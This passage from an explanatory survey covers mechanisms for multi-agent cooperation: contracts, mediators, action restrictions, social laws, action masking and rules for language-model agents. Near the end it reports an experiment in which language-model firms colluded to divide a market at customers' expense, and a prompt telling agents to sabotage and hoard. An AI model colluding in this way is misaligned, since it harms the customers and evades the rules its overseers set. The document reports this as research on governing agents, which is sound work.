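Most of the proposed designs were sound, and one good design is enough if the other agents vote for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did, and in the public goods game 94% did. Success rates in the Trust Game were 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for every other model, probably in part because contracts there need larger payments. An agent that keeps the returns for itself gains 10 points, so the contract's payment for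 cooperating must exceed its payment for defecting by at least 10 points, compared with 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Mediators failed more often because, after the vote, GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable. This stage is easier with contracts, because players choose their moves knowing that everyone has signed, and a good contract makes the right move obvious.

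Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points from full cooperation. Claude's figure varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of its loss is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. As with gifts, a designer should check each agent's reward as well as the total.

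#### Does cooperation survive selection?

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. Over 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs took a growing share of the population. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with mediators and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. With these mechanisms, the models that cooperated well earned more than those that didn't, so users switching to the top earners increased cooperation.

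That is encouraging for a platform where users choose between existing models. It is weaker evidence about continued training, because the simulation only changes the proportions of six fixed models and can't produce a new strategy that exploits the rest.

Theory also allows a bad result. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract. This doesn't contradict Haupt and colleagues' theorem, because the rules differ. In *CoopEval* a contract needs every player's signature, so an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

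#### Contracts did worst in the Stag Hunt

The models also played a Stag Hunt, in which full cooperation earned each player 5 points. They averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators and 4.79 with repetition. Reputation was the least effective mechanism in the four dilemmas, but here the models averaged 4.96 with it, or 4.89 when it included fuller records.

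Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models. In a coordination failure, agents only need reassurance that others will cooperate, and a partner's record can provide that without a negotiation over payments.

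## Removing actions

Unlike contracts and mediators, which give agents new options they have to learn to use, a restriction removes options, and the environment enforces it. Restrictions can help a group because each agent benefits when the others can no longer take certain actions. They can't help an agent acting alone, because an agent that chooses well already ignores the options it doesn't want.

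Oesterle models action removal by adding a restrictor to the Markov game. At each step, the restrictor observes the current state and gives every agent a set of allowed actions. Rewards stay the same, and the restrictor does not need access to the agents' policies or learning algorithms. A uniform restriction gives all agents the same allowed set, while an individual restriction can differ between agents.

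### Braess's paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that closing a road can shorten everyone's journey. Suppose all drivers travel from S to T through P, Q or both. The road times below reproduce the journey times in Oesterle's version of the network. "Share" is the fraction of drivers who use the road.

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| S→P | 2 + 6 × share |
| Q→T | 2 + 6 × share |
| S→Q | 10 |
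| P→T | 10 |
| P→Q | 1 |

Without the road from P to Q, half the drivers go through P and half through Q, and each journey takes 5 + 10 = 15. If the road opens, the first driver to go S→P→Q→T needs only 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. Others follow, and once everyone has switched, the journey takes 8 + 1 + 8 = 17. Nobody switches back, because either old route now takes 8 + 10 = 18.

This is a social dilemma with many players. The trip from P to T takes at most 9 through Q and 10 by the direct road. The trip from S to Q likewise takes at most 9 through P and 10 by the direct road. Taking the shortcut is therefore a dominant strategy, like defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Closing the shortcut is like banning defection, except that drivers still have two routes to choose from.

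The closure doesn't quite minimize the average travel time. If exactly one driver in six took the shortcut, those drivers would need 12 and the rest 15.5, for an average of 14.92. But selfish drivers wouldn't keep to this split, because the rest would want to take the shortcut too.

The most that closing roads can save depends on how travel times rise with traffic. Oesterle cites a proof by Roughgarden and Tardos that if they rise linearly, the total travel time under selfish driving is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Closing roads can then save at most a quarter of the total time. How often a network contains a road worth closing is less clear. Valiant and Roughgarden proved that large random networks very probably contain one at a carefully chosen amount of traffic, but other work that Oesterle cites suggests that this is much rarer when the amount is chosen at random.

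### When the best closure depends on demand

A permanent closure is enough if all drivers make the same journey. Oesterle adds two towns, A and B, to the network to show what happens when they don't. The roads A→S and Q→B become congested in the same way as S→P, while A→Q and S→B always have a travel time of 19.

| Roads closed | Journey time if everyone goes from S to T | Journey time if everyone goes from A to B |
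|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| P→Q | 15 | 26 |
| S→Q | 17 | 25 |
| Both | 18 | 24 |

With all roads open, drivers from A to B go through S, P and Q, which takes 8 + 8 + 1 + 8 = 25. Closing only P→Q sends them along S→Q instead, which takes 26. Closing both P→Q and S→Q leaves no route from S to Q, so the drivers split between A→S→B and A→Q→B, which takes 5 + 19 = 24.

The best closure for each journey leaves the other worse off than no closure would. So if demand shifts during the day, the restrictor has to observe who is travelling and change the closures to match. A state-dependent restriction can do this, but each change gives the agents a new game to adapt to.

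### Two games with three actions

Two small games show how the same ban can help or harm. Both are symmetric, so the tables give only one agent's reward. The first is Oesterle's.

| Agent's action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Action a is never the best choice. Of the other two, c earns more than b against both b and c, so both agents play c and their total reward is 2. If the designer bans c, b earns more than a whatever the partner does. Both agents then play b, and the total rises to 4, the highest in the table. Actions b and c form a Prisoner's Dilemma by themselves, so both agents would still play c if the designer banned a instead. Action a only gives the agents an alternative to b once c is banned.

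The second game adapts another of Oesterle's examples.

| Agent's action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Here c is dominant, and two agents that play it get a total of 8. If the designer bans c, both play b and the total falls to 4. The highest total is 9, when one agent plays b for a reward of 3 and the other plays c for a reward of 6.

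### What a restriction can change

Restricting the agents' actions can't raise the highest welfare they could reach, because every outcome that remains was available before. It can only change which outcomes are stable. Oesterle therefore judges a restriction by the welfare of the game's worst equilibrium (its minimum equilibrium welfare), since the designer can't choose which equilibrium the agents reach. This standard is cautious, but learners in the Stag Hunt do usually end up in the worse equilibrium.

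The restriction can raise this minimum only if it removes at least one action that the agents use in the worst equilibrium. Otherwise that equilibrium survives, because the agents can still play it and have no new ways to deviate. Removing other actions could still affect how often learners reach it. But removing the worst equilibrium doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the second game above, the ban removed the only equilibrium, and the new one was half as good.

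A restriction can also fix a coordination failure without dictating exactly what the agents do. In the weak-link game described earlier, everyone receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort. If this multiple is larger than the cost of effort, it is an equilibrium for all agents to choose the same level, whichever level from 0 to 5 that is. In the worst equilibrium, nobody makes any effort. Requiring an effort of at least 3 removes the three worst equilibria and still leaves each agent three levels to choose from.

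Banning one action in a two-action game leaves agents no choice. Banning foraging in the Stag Hunt or defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore produces the best outcome immediately, without any learning. But the designer has to know the right action already, and could just as well have programmed the agents to take it.

#### Agents that need different roles

A uniform restriction can work even when agents should act differently. Closing P→Q to all drivers, for example, leads them to split between the two remaining routes, because congestion on one makes the other more attractive. Oesterle argues that uniform restrictions can only solve games in which all agents should act alike, because any action that one agent needs must stay open to everyone, but this claim is too strong. A uniform ban fails when the best outcome requires some agents to take the action they are all tempted to take,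 as with c in the second game.

An individual restriction solves that game. If the designer bans c for only one agent, that agent plays b, the other plays c, and the total is 9. But the restricted agent gets 3, less than the 4 it would get without any ban, and its partner gets 6. Oesterle's two-driver version of the road network has the same problem. Banning the shortcut for both drivers raises the guaranteed total from 2 to 4, and letting only one of them use it would raise the total to 5.

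Oesterle suggests making rules that remove actions fair by using chance or conditions that apply to everyone. A motorway entrance might admit each car with a probability of 30%, or admit only drivers who will stay on the motorway for more than 20 miles. In a large population, the random rule admits roughly the intended proportion of cars.

In a small group, the random draws have to be linked. If one coin toss decides which of the two agents may not play c, the total is always 9 and each agent averages 4.5, more than without a ban. If each agent's ban depends on its own coin toss, both agents lose c a quarter of the time, and neither loses it another quarter of the time. The average total is then 7.5, less than the 8 they get without restrictions. With separate draws, the best ban probability is 1/6, which raises the average only to about 8.17.

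### Finding a good restriction

With k actions there are 2ᵏ possible sets of allowed actions, and the best set may differ from state to state. Removing one more action may have no effect or may change everyone's behaviour, so a designer can't rely on finding a good restriction through small improvements. For road networks, Oesterle cites a proof by Roughgarden that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result closer than a factor of n/2 to that of the best choice of roads to close, where n is the number of junctions.

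Oesterle developed three methods, each of which avoids part of the problem by making extra assumptions.

#### Banning the most harmful actions

The first method uses only what the agents visibly do. Before each step, the restrictor:

1. Takes the frequency with which each agent has chosen each action in the current state as the probability that it will do so again.
2. Multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of every combination of actions, and weights each combination by the cost of the state that it leads to.
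3. Bans the single action that contributes most to the expected cost, and repeats this until the expected cost is below a chosen threshold.

Every agent always keeps the option of doing nothing.

Oesterle tested this in a simulated smart home with seven on/off variables, such as the heating and the lights. Two, three or five agents could each switch one variable per step, and the restrictor had to prevent the heating from running while the window was open. Without restrictions, this happened about a quarter of the time. The restrictor made it much rarer and needed fewer bans as it learned which actions were dangerous. The benefit shrank as the number of agents grew.

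The calculation also becomes impractical in larger groups. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 combinations of actions, and ten agents have more than 60 million.

More seriously, the method assumes that banning an action won't change the agents' relative preferences among the remaining ones. This held in the test because each agent followed a fixed, randomly generated policy, but agents that learn will look for the next best way to earn reward. The method also wouldn't help in the road network, where every driver takes the shortcut, so past choices don't show what drivers would do without it. It is better suited to keeping a system out of known bad states than to changing an equilibrium.

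#### A restrictor that learns

The second method trains the restrictor by reinforcement learning. The restrictor acts by choosing which set of actions to allow, and its environment includes the agents. The designer only has to specify a reward for the restrictor, such as the group's welfare.

The main test was a game that Oesterle calls the Dining Diplomats' Problem. Agents sit in a circle, and each repeatedly plays a card that only it and its two neighbours can see. The aim is for everyone to play the same card. The restrictor sees all the cards and earns a reward of 1 when they all match, while each agent earns 1 when its card matches both neighbours' cards. Oesterle trained each version ten times, for 5 million steps per run.

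With five agents and three cards, the agents did fairly well without a restrictor and almost perfectly with one. With 15 agents and seven cards, the agents never all matched without a restrictor. With 20 agents and ten cards, the restrictor got them to match in more than 15–20% of steps in four of the ten runs, while banning about half the cards.

Oesterle concludes that leaving agents some freedom works better than full control, because they know more about their immediate surroundings. The experiment only weakly supports this. In the "fully controlled" version, the restrictor could still allow several cards. The actual difference was that agents earned reward only when the whole circle matched. The comparison therefore shows that agents learn more easily from frequent local rewards. A designer could also have solved the game perfectly at every size by allowing only one card. The learning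 restrictor found this solution in the smallest game but not in the largest.

Oesterle tried penalising the restrictor for every action it banned, to encourage it to leave the agents as much freedom as possible. The restrictor dropped nearly all its bans early in training and only later found more effective ones. Results were much worse than without the penalty, even when Oesterle left the penalty out of the score, and in many runs the agents never all matched, even in small games. The likely reason is that the penalty applies from the first step, whereas the restrictor has to try a ban to learn its benefits. A designer could instead train without a penalty and then test which bans can be removed, though Oesterle did not try this.

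Oesterle also trained a restrictor on the road network from S to T. It could close any combination of the five roads that left a route open. It learned to close the middle road, which cut the average journey time from about 17 to about 15. This was an easy case because there were at most 32 combinations and the drivers always recalculated their shortest route from the current travel times. If the agents have to learn their routes, the restrictor must wait for them to settle before it can measure the effect of a closure, so it gets far fewer useful observations from the same amount of training.

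#### Searching from the worst equilibrium

The third method, AROGU (Action-Space Restrictor for Optimal Governance Utility), is for one-shot games in which each agent chooses a number from a range, such as a quantity to produce. It looks for the best uniform restriction:

1. Calculate the worst equilibrium under the current restriction.
2. For each action that the agents use in that equilibrium, create a new candidate restriction by also banning a small interval around the action.
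3. Repeat this for every candidate until no actions are left to ban.
4. Choose the candidate whose worst equilibrium has the highest welfare.

The search can skip bans that leave the worst equilibrium intact, because they can't raise the minimum. Oesterle proves that AROGU finds the best restriction if the intervals are small enough, every restricted game has an equilibrium, and the program can calculate the worst one.

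One of Oesterle's test games is a version of Braess's paradox in which two agents each decide what share of their traffic to send over the shortcut. With one choice of road times, agent 1's reward is

−4x₁² + 8x₁ − 4x₂ + 17,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two agents' shares. Agent 1 does best with x₁ = 1 whatever its partner does, and the same goes for agent 2, so each gets 17. If neither may send more than half its traffic over the shortcut, each sends exactly half and gets 18, the best possible result. Closing the shortcut altogether would gain nothing, because each agent would get 17 again.

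A partial limit can therefore work where a complete ban doesn't. Oesterle found the same in a simulation of two car parks with ten spaces each. Closing four spaces at the more popular one gave the best results, and closing all ten or none was worse.

In the tests, AROGU's restrictions came close to the best ones that Oesterle had calculated by hand, including a limit on production in a market game that raised the guaranteed profit by about 12.5%. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the range, but in the market game it grew only with the square of that size.

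The greater drawback is that the designer must know every agent's reward function for the program to calculate an equilibrium. The tests used simple quadratic reward functions. A designer with that much information can sometimes work out the restriction without a search, as Oesterle did to check the results. AROGU also doesn't yet handle games with several states or with actions made up of more than one number.

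Oesterle measures how much freedom a restriction takes away by the proportion of actions it bans, which can be misleading. In another version of the two-agent traffic game, agent 1's reward is −4x₁² + 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 17, and the best outcome is for neither agent to use the shortcut. Banning every share above 0 and up to one half achieves this. By Oesterle's measure, the agents keep half their freedom because they may still send more than half their traffic over the shortcut, but that would be so slow that they always choose 0. A designer who wants to preserve the agents' freedom should therefore count only the options they might actually use.

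### Social laws

Researchers coordinated artificial agents by forbidding actions long before they trained restrictors. In the 1990s, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are rules that a designer fixes before the system starts. Traffic laws for robots, for example, make it much easier for each robot to plan its movements because it can rely on the others not to make certain moves.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, examined what happens when selfish agents can break such laws. They imagine a warehouse in which every robot must return its tools to storage. The law works well until a new designer builds a robot that saves time by leaving tools wherever it used them. The other robots then waste time and fail at their tasks because they expect every robot to obey.

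In their numerical example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. Under a law that requires cooperation, every agent gets 2, but a newcomer that learns of the law also learns that it can get 10 by defecting.

Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the designer build some agents to punish offenders, in this game by defecting against them from then on. If an offender meets punishers in a fraction p of its encounters and obedient agents in the rest, it averages 10 − 15p. This is below 2 only if p is more than 8/15, so the designer would need punishers in more than half of the offender's encounters, and they would have to recognise the offender. If potential offenders know about the punishment in advance and act rationally, the punishers never need to punish anyone.

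An enforced restriction makes the forbidden action impossible, so no agent has to punish it. The designer must control the environment to enforce the restriction, whereas punishment only requires control of enough of the agents in it.

### Agents that give up their own actions

Agents can also restrict themselves. In the Stag Hunt, if one agent visibly gives up foraging, its partner earns 2 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so both hunt. The first agent therefore gains from having fewer options. A designer could get the same result by restricting one agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, an agent that gives up defecting is exploited by its partner, who defects and leaves the restricted agent with −3 instead of −2.

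In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied what two players can achieve by taking turns giving up actions. The players can reach some good outcomes that neither could have brought about with a single commitment. But deciding whether they can reach a particular outcome this way is NP-complete, even with a fixed number of turns, so probably no fast method exists for large games.

The players can achieve much more if they can also give up *mixed strategies*, meaning particular probabilities of choosing each action. Deng and Conitzer prove that the players can then reach every desirable combination of payoffs, and give an efficient method for approximately reaching them.

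The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why it helps to let agents promise to cooperate with some probability. Suppose two agents take turns raising the probability they promise. Each percentage point lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.01 and raises its partner's by 0.02. An agent gains from a further step if its partner responds with one more than half as large, and would otherwise stop. If each step is 90% as large as the one before, both agents always have a reason to continue, and their promises can come close to full cooperation. If an agent instead gives up defection all at once, it has no further step to offer, so its partner has no reason to respond in kind.

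In practice, agents often give up a resource instead of a single action. *Disarmament Games With Resource*, a follow-up to Deng and Conitzer's work, covers this case. Removing a resource rules out every strategy that uses it, just as closing a road rules out every route along it. Finding good outcomes is again NP-complete if players must give up whole resources. If they can give up fractions of a resource, a result similar to the one for mixed strategies holds.

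Promises about probabilities are hard to check, because one play of the game reveals only one action. A promise never to take a certain action is easier to check, since anyone who sees the agent's move can tell whether it kept its word. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines when such promises, made by one player or both, are certain to leave no player worse off, even if nobody can predict which equilibrium the players would choose. Deciding whether a single proposed promise meets this standard is at least as hard as deciding whether two games are identical except for the names of their actions.

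When the agents belong to different owners, a designer can support such promises by adding an action that permanently removes one of an agent's other actions. The environment then enforces the promise, and each owner decides whether to make it. This could be enough for cooperation in a Stag Hunt, where one agent's promise to hunt makes hunting the better choice for the other. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the owners would need a version that takes effect only if both agree, which makes it a contract without payments.

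## Practical limits on changing an action space

Adding an action to an agent has an effect only if the environment implements it. For gifts, the environment must take reward from the giver and credit it to the recipient. For contracts, it must collect payments even from agents that would now do better by not paying, and for bans, it must stop agents from taking the banned action. A designer who builds the simulator can program all of this, but one who trains a single agent to act among strangers usually can't.

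### Control over the environment

According to Oesterle, an action space is easiest to change on a digital platform where the agents are programs that act by sending messages. The operator processes every message before it takes effect, and can therefore reject a banned action or start accepting a new one. Physical systems and systems that include people have no such checkpoint. A robot can drive down a closed road unless something blocks it, and Oesterle points out that enforcement ultimately rests on physical power.

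An agent can gain the most from breaking a ban when everyone else obeys it. In the road network described earlier, closing the shortcut cuts everyone's journey from 17 to 15, but if the closure is only a sign, the first driver to ignore it has a journey of 11. The operator can add a fine, which is explicit reward shaping. If the operator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to be worth more than 40 to outweigh the 4 saved.

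An operator can sometimes restrict a resource instead of policing the agents. In Oesterle's simulation of two car parks, the operator can close some spaces with a few barriers, without anyone having to check where each driver goes.

The designer of a single agent has fewer options. They can restrict that agent's actions, which helps in a Stag Hunt if the partner can see the restriction. They can also use what the platform already offers, such as payments or escrow (a third party holds the money until both sides have delivered). Both approaches require a partner that can respond. For example, a gift won't change the behaviour of an agent whose training ended before gifts existed, unless that agent can still adapt to what it observes.

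### A currency that both sides value

In a simulator, a gift of 1 lowers the giver's reward and raises the recipient's. When agents have different owners, the giver has to transfer something such as money or computing time, which the two agents may not value equally.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent B's cooperation lowers its own reward by 1 and raises agent A's by 2. Suppose A pays B g units of a currency for cooperating, and one unit is worth v_A to A and v_B to B, measured in each agent's own rewards. B gains if g is above 1/v_B, and A gains if g is below 2/v_A. Both can gain only if v_A is less than twice v_B, so no payment benefits both if, for example, A values the currency three times as much as B does.

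A contract that fines defectors is easier to set, because the fine has to exceed 1/v for whichever agent values the currency less but has no upper limit in theory. Very unequal reward scales still cause trouble, as in Oesterle's example of one agent with rewards between 0 and 10 and another with rewards between 100 and 1,000. A fine large enough to influence the second agent may outweigh all of the first agent's other rewards. Restrictions and mediators avoid this problem because they don't transfer any reward.

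### Fixed action sets in software

Software may limit even a designer who has full control of the environment. Many reinforcement learning libraries follow the conventions of Gym, a standard interface between one agent and its environment, or PettingZoo, its counterpart for several agents. Both typically keep an agent's set of available actions fixed throughout an episode. Recent versions of PettingZoo seem to allow changes, but Oesterle found its documentation inconsistent, with one passage explaining how to change an agent's action space and another forbidding it.

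A policy network usually has one output per action, so adding actions means changing the network. For example, if an agent with two actions gains the option to attach a gift to either one, its network needs four outputs instead of two. The new outputs start untrained, and the other agents have never encountered the new actions, so all the agents need more training. A designer who expects to add actions later can reserve outputs for them at the start and block those outputs until then.

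The usual way to block an action is an action mask, a list of which actions are allowed at the current step. As Huang and Ontañón (2020) explain in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, the network gives each action a score, and the software replaces the scores of blocked actions with a huge negative number before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes the same operation as adding log m to each score, where m is 1 for an allowed action and approaches 0 for a blocked one.

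Suppose four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 1/4. Masking the third action blocks it and raises the probability of each of the others to 1/3. If the agent then picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, learning changes the four scores in proportion to 2/3, −1/3, 0 and −1/3, leaving the blocked action's score unchanged. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't distort learning.

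The learning step has to use the same mask as the choice of action, and it is easy to forget to apply it there. When Huang and Ontañón applied the mask only to the choice, agents on their largest map needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the mask was applied to both.

Masks suit short lists of discrete actions. The version of the video game Dota 2 that OpenAI used has 1,837,080 actions, so a mask with one byte per action takes about 1.8 megabytes for every step that the learner stores, or nearly 2 gigabytes for a thousand steps. Splitting each action into parts saves most of this memory. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, an action specifies a unit, a type of move, a target and other details. The largest map has about 3 billion combinations, but the network needs only 1,188 outputs, one for each option within each part. However, separate masks for the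 parts can't rule out a specific combination. They can forbid attacking or forbid a certain target, but they can't forbid just one unit from attacking that target.

#### DRAMA

Oesterle and Tim Grams wrote DRAMA, an extension of PettingZoo, to handle restrictions that masks represent badly or not at all. The full action space stays fixed. Before an agent moves, a restrictor chooses which actions are currently allowed, and DRAMA adds this restriction to the agent's observation. The restrictor is an ordinary PettingZoo agent whose actions are restrictions, so a designer can program it or train it with existing algorithms.

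For discrete actions, DRAMA can store an ordinary mask or a list of the allowed actions, which is much shorter when few are allowed. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, it can store a union of allowed intervals or divide the range into equal buckets and allow or forbid each one. A designer can also supply a test that accepts or rejects any action, which works for allowed regions with shapes such as a circle. But DRAMA can't convert such a test into the fixed-length input that most networks need.

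If an agent picks a forbidden action, DRAMA stops with an error by default. The designer can instead have it substitute a random allowed action or the nearest allowed one, and this choice affects what agents learn. In Oesterle's three-action game, banning c raised the total reward from 2 to 4. When the partner plays b in this game, choosing b earns 2. Under random replacement, choosing c leads to a or b with equal probability, earning 0 or 2 for an average of 1, so the agent learns to avoid c. If DRAMA instead replaces c with b as the nearest action, both choices earn 2, so the agent has no reason to stop choosing c and could play it again once the ban ends.

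Oesterle and Grams tested the nearest-action rule on a navigation task. One agent had to cross a 15 × 15 field with seven randomly placed obstacles that it couldn't see, choosing its direction at each step. Without restrictions, it often got stuck repeating a blocked move. When DRAMA changed each blocked direction to the nearest free one, the agent reached the goal in far more of the test fields, though its routes remained long. The comparison favors DRAMA because the restrictions contained information about the obstacles that the unrestricted agent never received. The test shows that DRAMA can handle continuous ranges, but it provides no evidence about cooperation because it involved only one agent.

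### Learning speed and final skill

Researchers who train single agents have long removed actions just to make learning easier. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this practice in several video games. On one StarCraft II task, agents hardly learned without a mask that blocked unavailable actions, and removing other unneeded actions also improved their final performance. On two simpler StarCraft II tasks, neither change helped. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game, agents learned more slowly when they could walk backward, probably because random steps forward and backward cancel out. But in the harder Doom scenarios, agents with more buttons ended up playing better. Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with only the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn.

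Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them. Their agents had to harvest resources on maps of four sizes. A randomly chosen unit was valid with probability 1/8 on the smallest map and 1/288 on the largest. Agents with a mask reached the target of 40 points on every map. With penalties, some agents reached the target on the smallest map. On the other three, they rarely found a valid action to learn from and averaged at most 1 point, whatever the size of the penalty.

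Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a further reason why unmasked agents struggle. Suppose an agent can descend only at a staircase. Everywhere else, trying to descend wastes a turn, so learning lowers the score of that action. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent may not have reached yet. The researchers prove that, when the agent first gets there, the probability of descending is at most

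e^(−K)/n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total reduction in the score that has carried over from other states. The proof assumes that all actions start out equally likely, that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the network represents the staircase somewhat like the places already visited.

In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 2% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. The final scores differed much less. With the largest network, agents scored 45.6 with an action mask and 43.9 without one. With the simplest network, they scored 30.4 and 26.9. In an easier version of the game, the mask made almost no difference to the final score.

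Cooperative actions may be especially prone to this suppression, since many are useful only in certain places or at certain moments. Cleaning a river has no effect away from the river, and agents can sign a contract only during negotiation. The agents in these studies were not trained to cooperate, but masking cooperative actions wherever they have no effect has little downside and should help agents find them.

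Removing an action because it looks harmful or pointless is risky. In the shared orchard described earlier, agents used a beam to remove rivals from the game, which eventually kept the group from exhausting the apples. Deleting the beam to simplify learning would have removed that protection.

### Actions that exist only in training

Some designers control the environment only during training. They can add gifts or bans in the simulator, but the agents will later act without them. Cooperation should continue after the gifts or bans are removed if it is an equilibrium of the original game and the agents are still in its basin of attraction at that point.

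Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so contracts, mediators and bans sustain it only while they are in place. Lifting the ban on c in the three-action game has the same effect. Agents that had stopped learning would keep playing b, but any new agent could exploit them.

In the one-shot Stag Hunt, Wang and colleagues treat gifts as a training aid only, since gifts don't change the equilibria. But a designer who removes the gift action too early can still push the agents away from hunting together. Suppose each agent hunts without a gift 30% of the time, hunts with a gift 60% of the time and forages 10% of the time. Each then hunts with probability 0.9, just above the 7/8 at which hunting and foraging earn the same. If the designer masks both gift actions, the remaining probabilities become 75% hunting and 25% foraging. Hunting then earns an average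 of 0 and foraging earns 1, so the agents drift toward foraging. The designer can avoid this by treating "hunt and give" as plain "hunt", which keeps the probability of hunting at 0.9.

In repeated games, by contrast, an agent may cooperate only because it expects gifts, and it will stop soon after they disappear.

A mediator makes the moves for agents that delegate to it, so agents that always delegate get no practice in cooperating themselves. If the designer later removes the "commit" action from a Stag Hunt, the agents may be no better at hunting together than when they started.

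A temporary ban on foraging can fail for a similar reason, depending on how the agents learn. While foraging is masked, a softmax policy hunts with probability 1 whatever its scores are, so the policy gradient is zero and both scores stay at their starting values. When the ban ends, the agent goes back to choosing at random, and two such agents usually end up foraging. Q-learners do better because they learn during the ban that hunting is worth 2. Afterwards they find that foraging earns only 1, so they keep hunting as long as they don't explore too much. With policy-gradient agents, a designer could instead leave foraging available but penalise it temporarily, so that the scores change.

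Experiments with single agents confirm that a policy can depend heavily on its action mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, average scores fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. Zabounidis and colleagues saw a drop from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax. Their agents had never needed to learn when an action was valid, because the mask had always blocked invalid ones.

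They largely solved this by training the network to also predict which actions the mask would allow. After training, the agent used its own predictions as a mask and scored 43.2, about the same as agents trained without a mask. The training gave more weight to prediction mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour, and a version without this weighting scored only 21.2.

An agent could learn to predict a designer's bans in the same way and apply them in a new environment. But the agent would gain by ignoring a ban on defecting, unlike a mask on an impossible move. The method would therefore suit frozen agents that the designer controls. An owner who wanted more reward could switch the predictions off.

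### How much to restrict

The number of possible restrictions doubles with each added action and becomes enormous if the restriction can differ between states. Six actions and ten states already allow 64¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. A trained restrictor can represent any set of allowed actions with one yes-or-no output per action, but it still has to learn which sets work. DRAMA also lets a designer give the restrictor a short list of restrictions to choose from, which is more practical when some sensible candidates are already known.

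Restrictions also reduce the agents' autonomy. When the agents act for people, this raises the question of what entitles the designer to limit them. Oesterle also gives practical reasons to restrict less. The designer may not know what the agents want, in which case their free choices are the best available evidence. A large group of agents can find solutions that a single restrictor could not. Traders may also leave a market that becomes too restrictive. In the earlier game where a ban on one agent raised the total reward from 8 to 9, that agent's reward fell from 4 to 3, which gives its owner a good reason to leave. Oesterle suggests choosing the mildest of the restrictions that work equally well.

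### Rules and permissions for language models

A language model acts by writing text. Some of this text calls tools, which are functions that other software runs for the model, such as searching a database or making a payment. A written rule in the prompt against payments doesn't stop the model from calling the payment tool. But if the model lacks permission, the software refuses to run the call, and the payment can't happen that way. Only the missing permission is a restriction in the sense used so far.

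*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with enforced sanctions. Pairs of language models ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of each product to make. The firms could profit at their customers' expense by dividing the market between them, so here the designer wanted the agents to cooperate less. In one condition, the prompt banned collusion. In another, a separate program checked the public market results against published rules and applied the listed sanctions.

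Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without governance and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with sanctions. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. The program never changed or blocked the firms' decisions, so the experiment is good evidence that consequences work better than instructions, but it doesn't test permissions.

Written rules can help more when they tell agents how to coordinate. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) placed six copies of a language model on a small grid, in two teams that each had to collect materials for a building. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least, which gave agents a reason to sabotage one another. Agents could attack and steal throughout the game.

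The researchers scored each set of rules by adding 0.5 times the progress on the buildings and 0.3 times the share of agents that survived, then subtracting 0.2 times the amount of conflict. The highest possible score was 0.6. To find better rules, they had another copy of the model repeatedly rewrite the most successful sets, and they tested each new version in two simulated games.

| Rules in the prompt | Score | Progress on buildings | Share of actions that were social, such as messages |
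|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Five rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Seven evolved rules | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The top evolved rule was to deposit needed materials immediately. Other rules were to work on whatever the team lacked most, to report only clusters of at least two resources, and to avoid aggression unless attacked. Agents told to be helpful spent most of their turns sending messages about helping. Agents with the evolved rules could predict what their teammates would do and had little need to talk.

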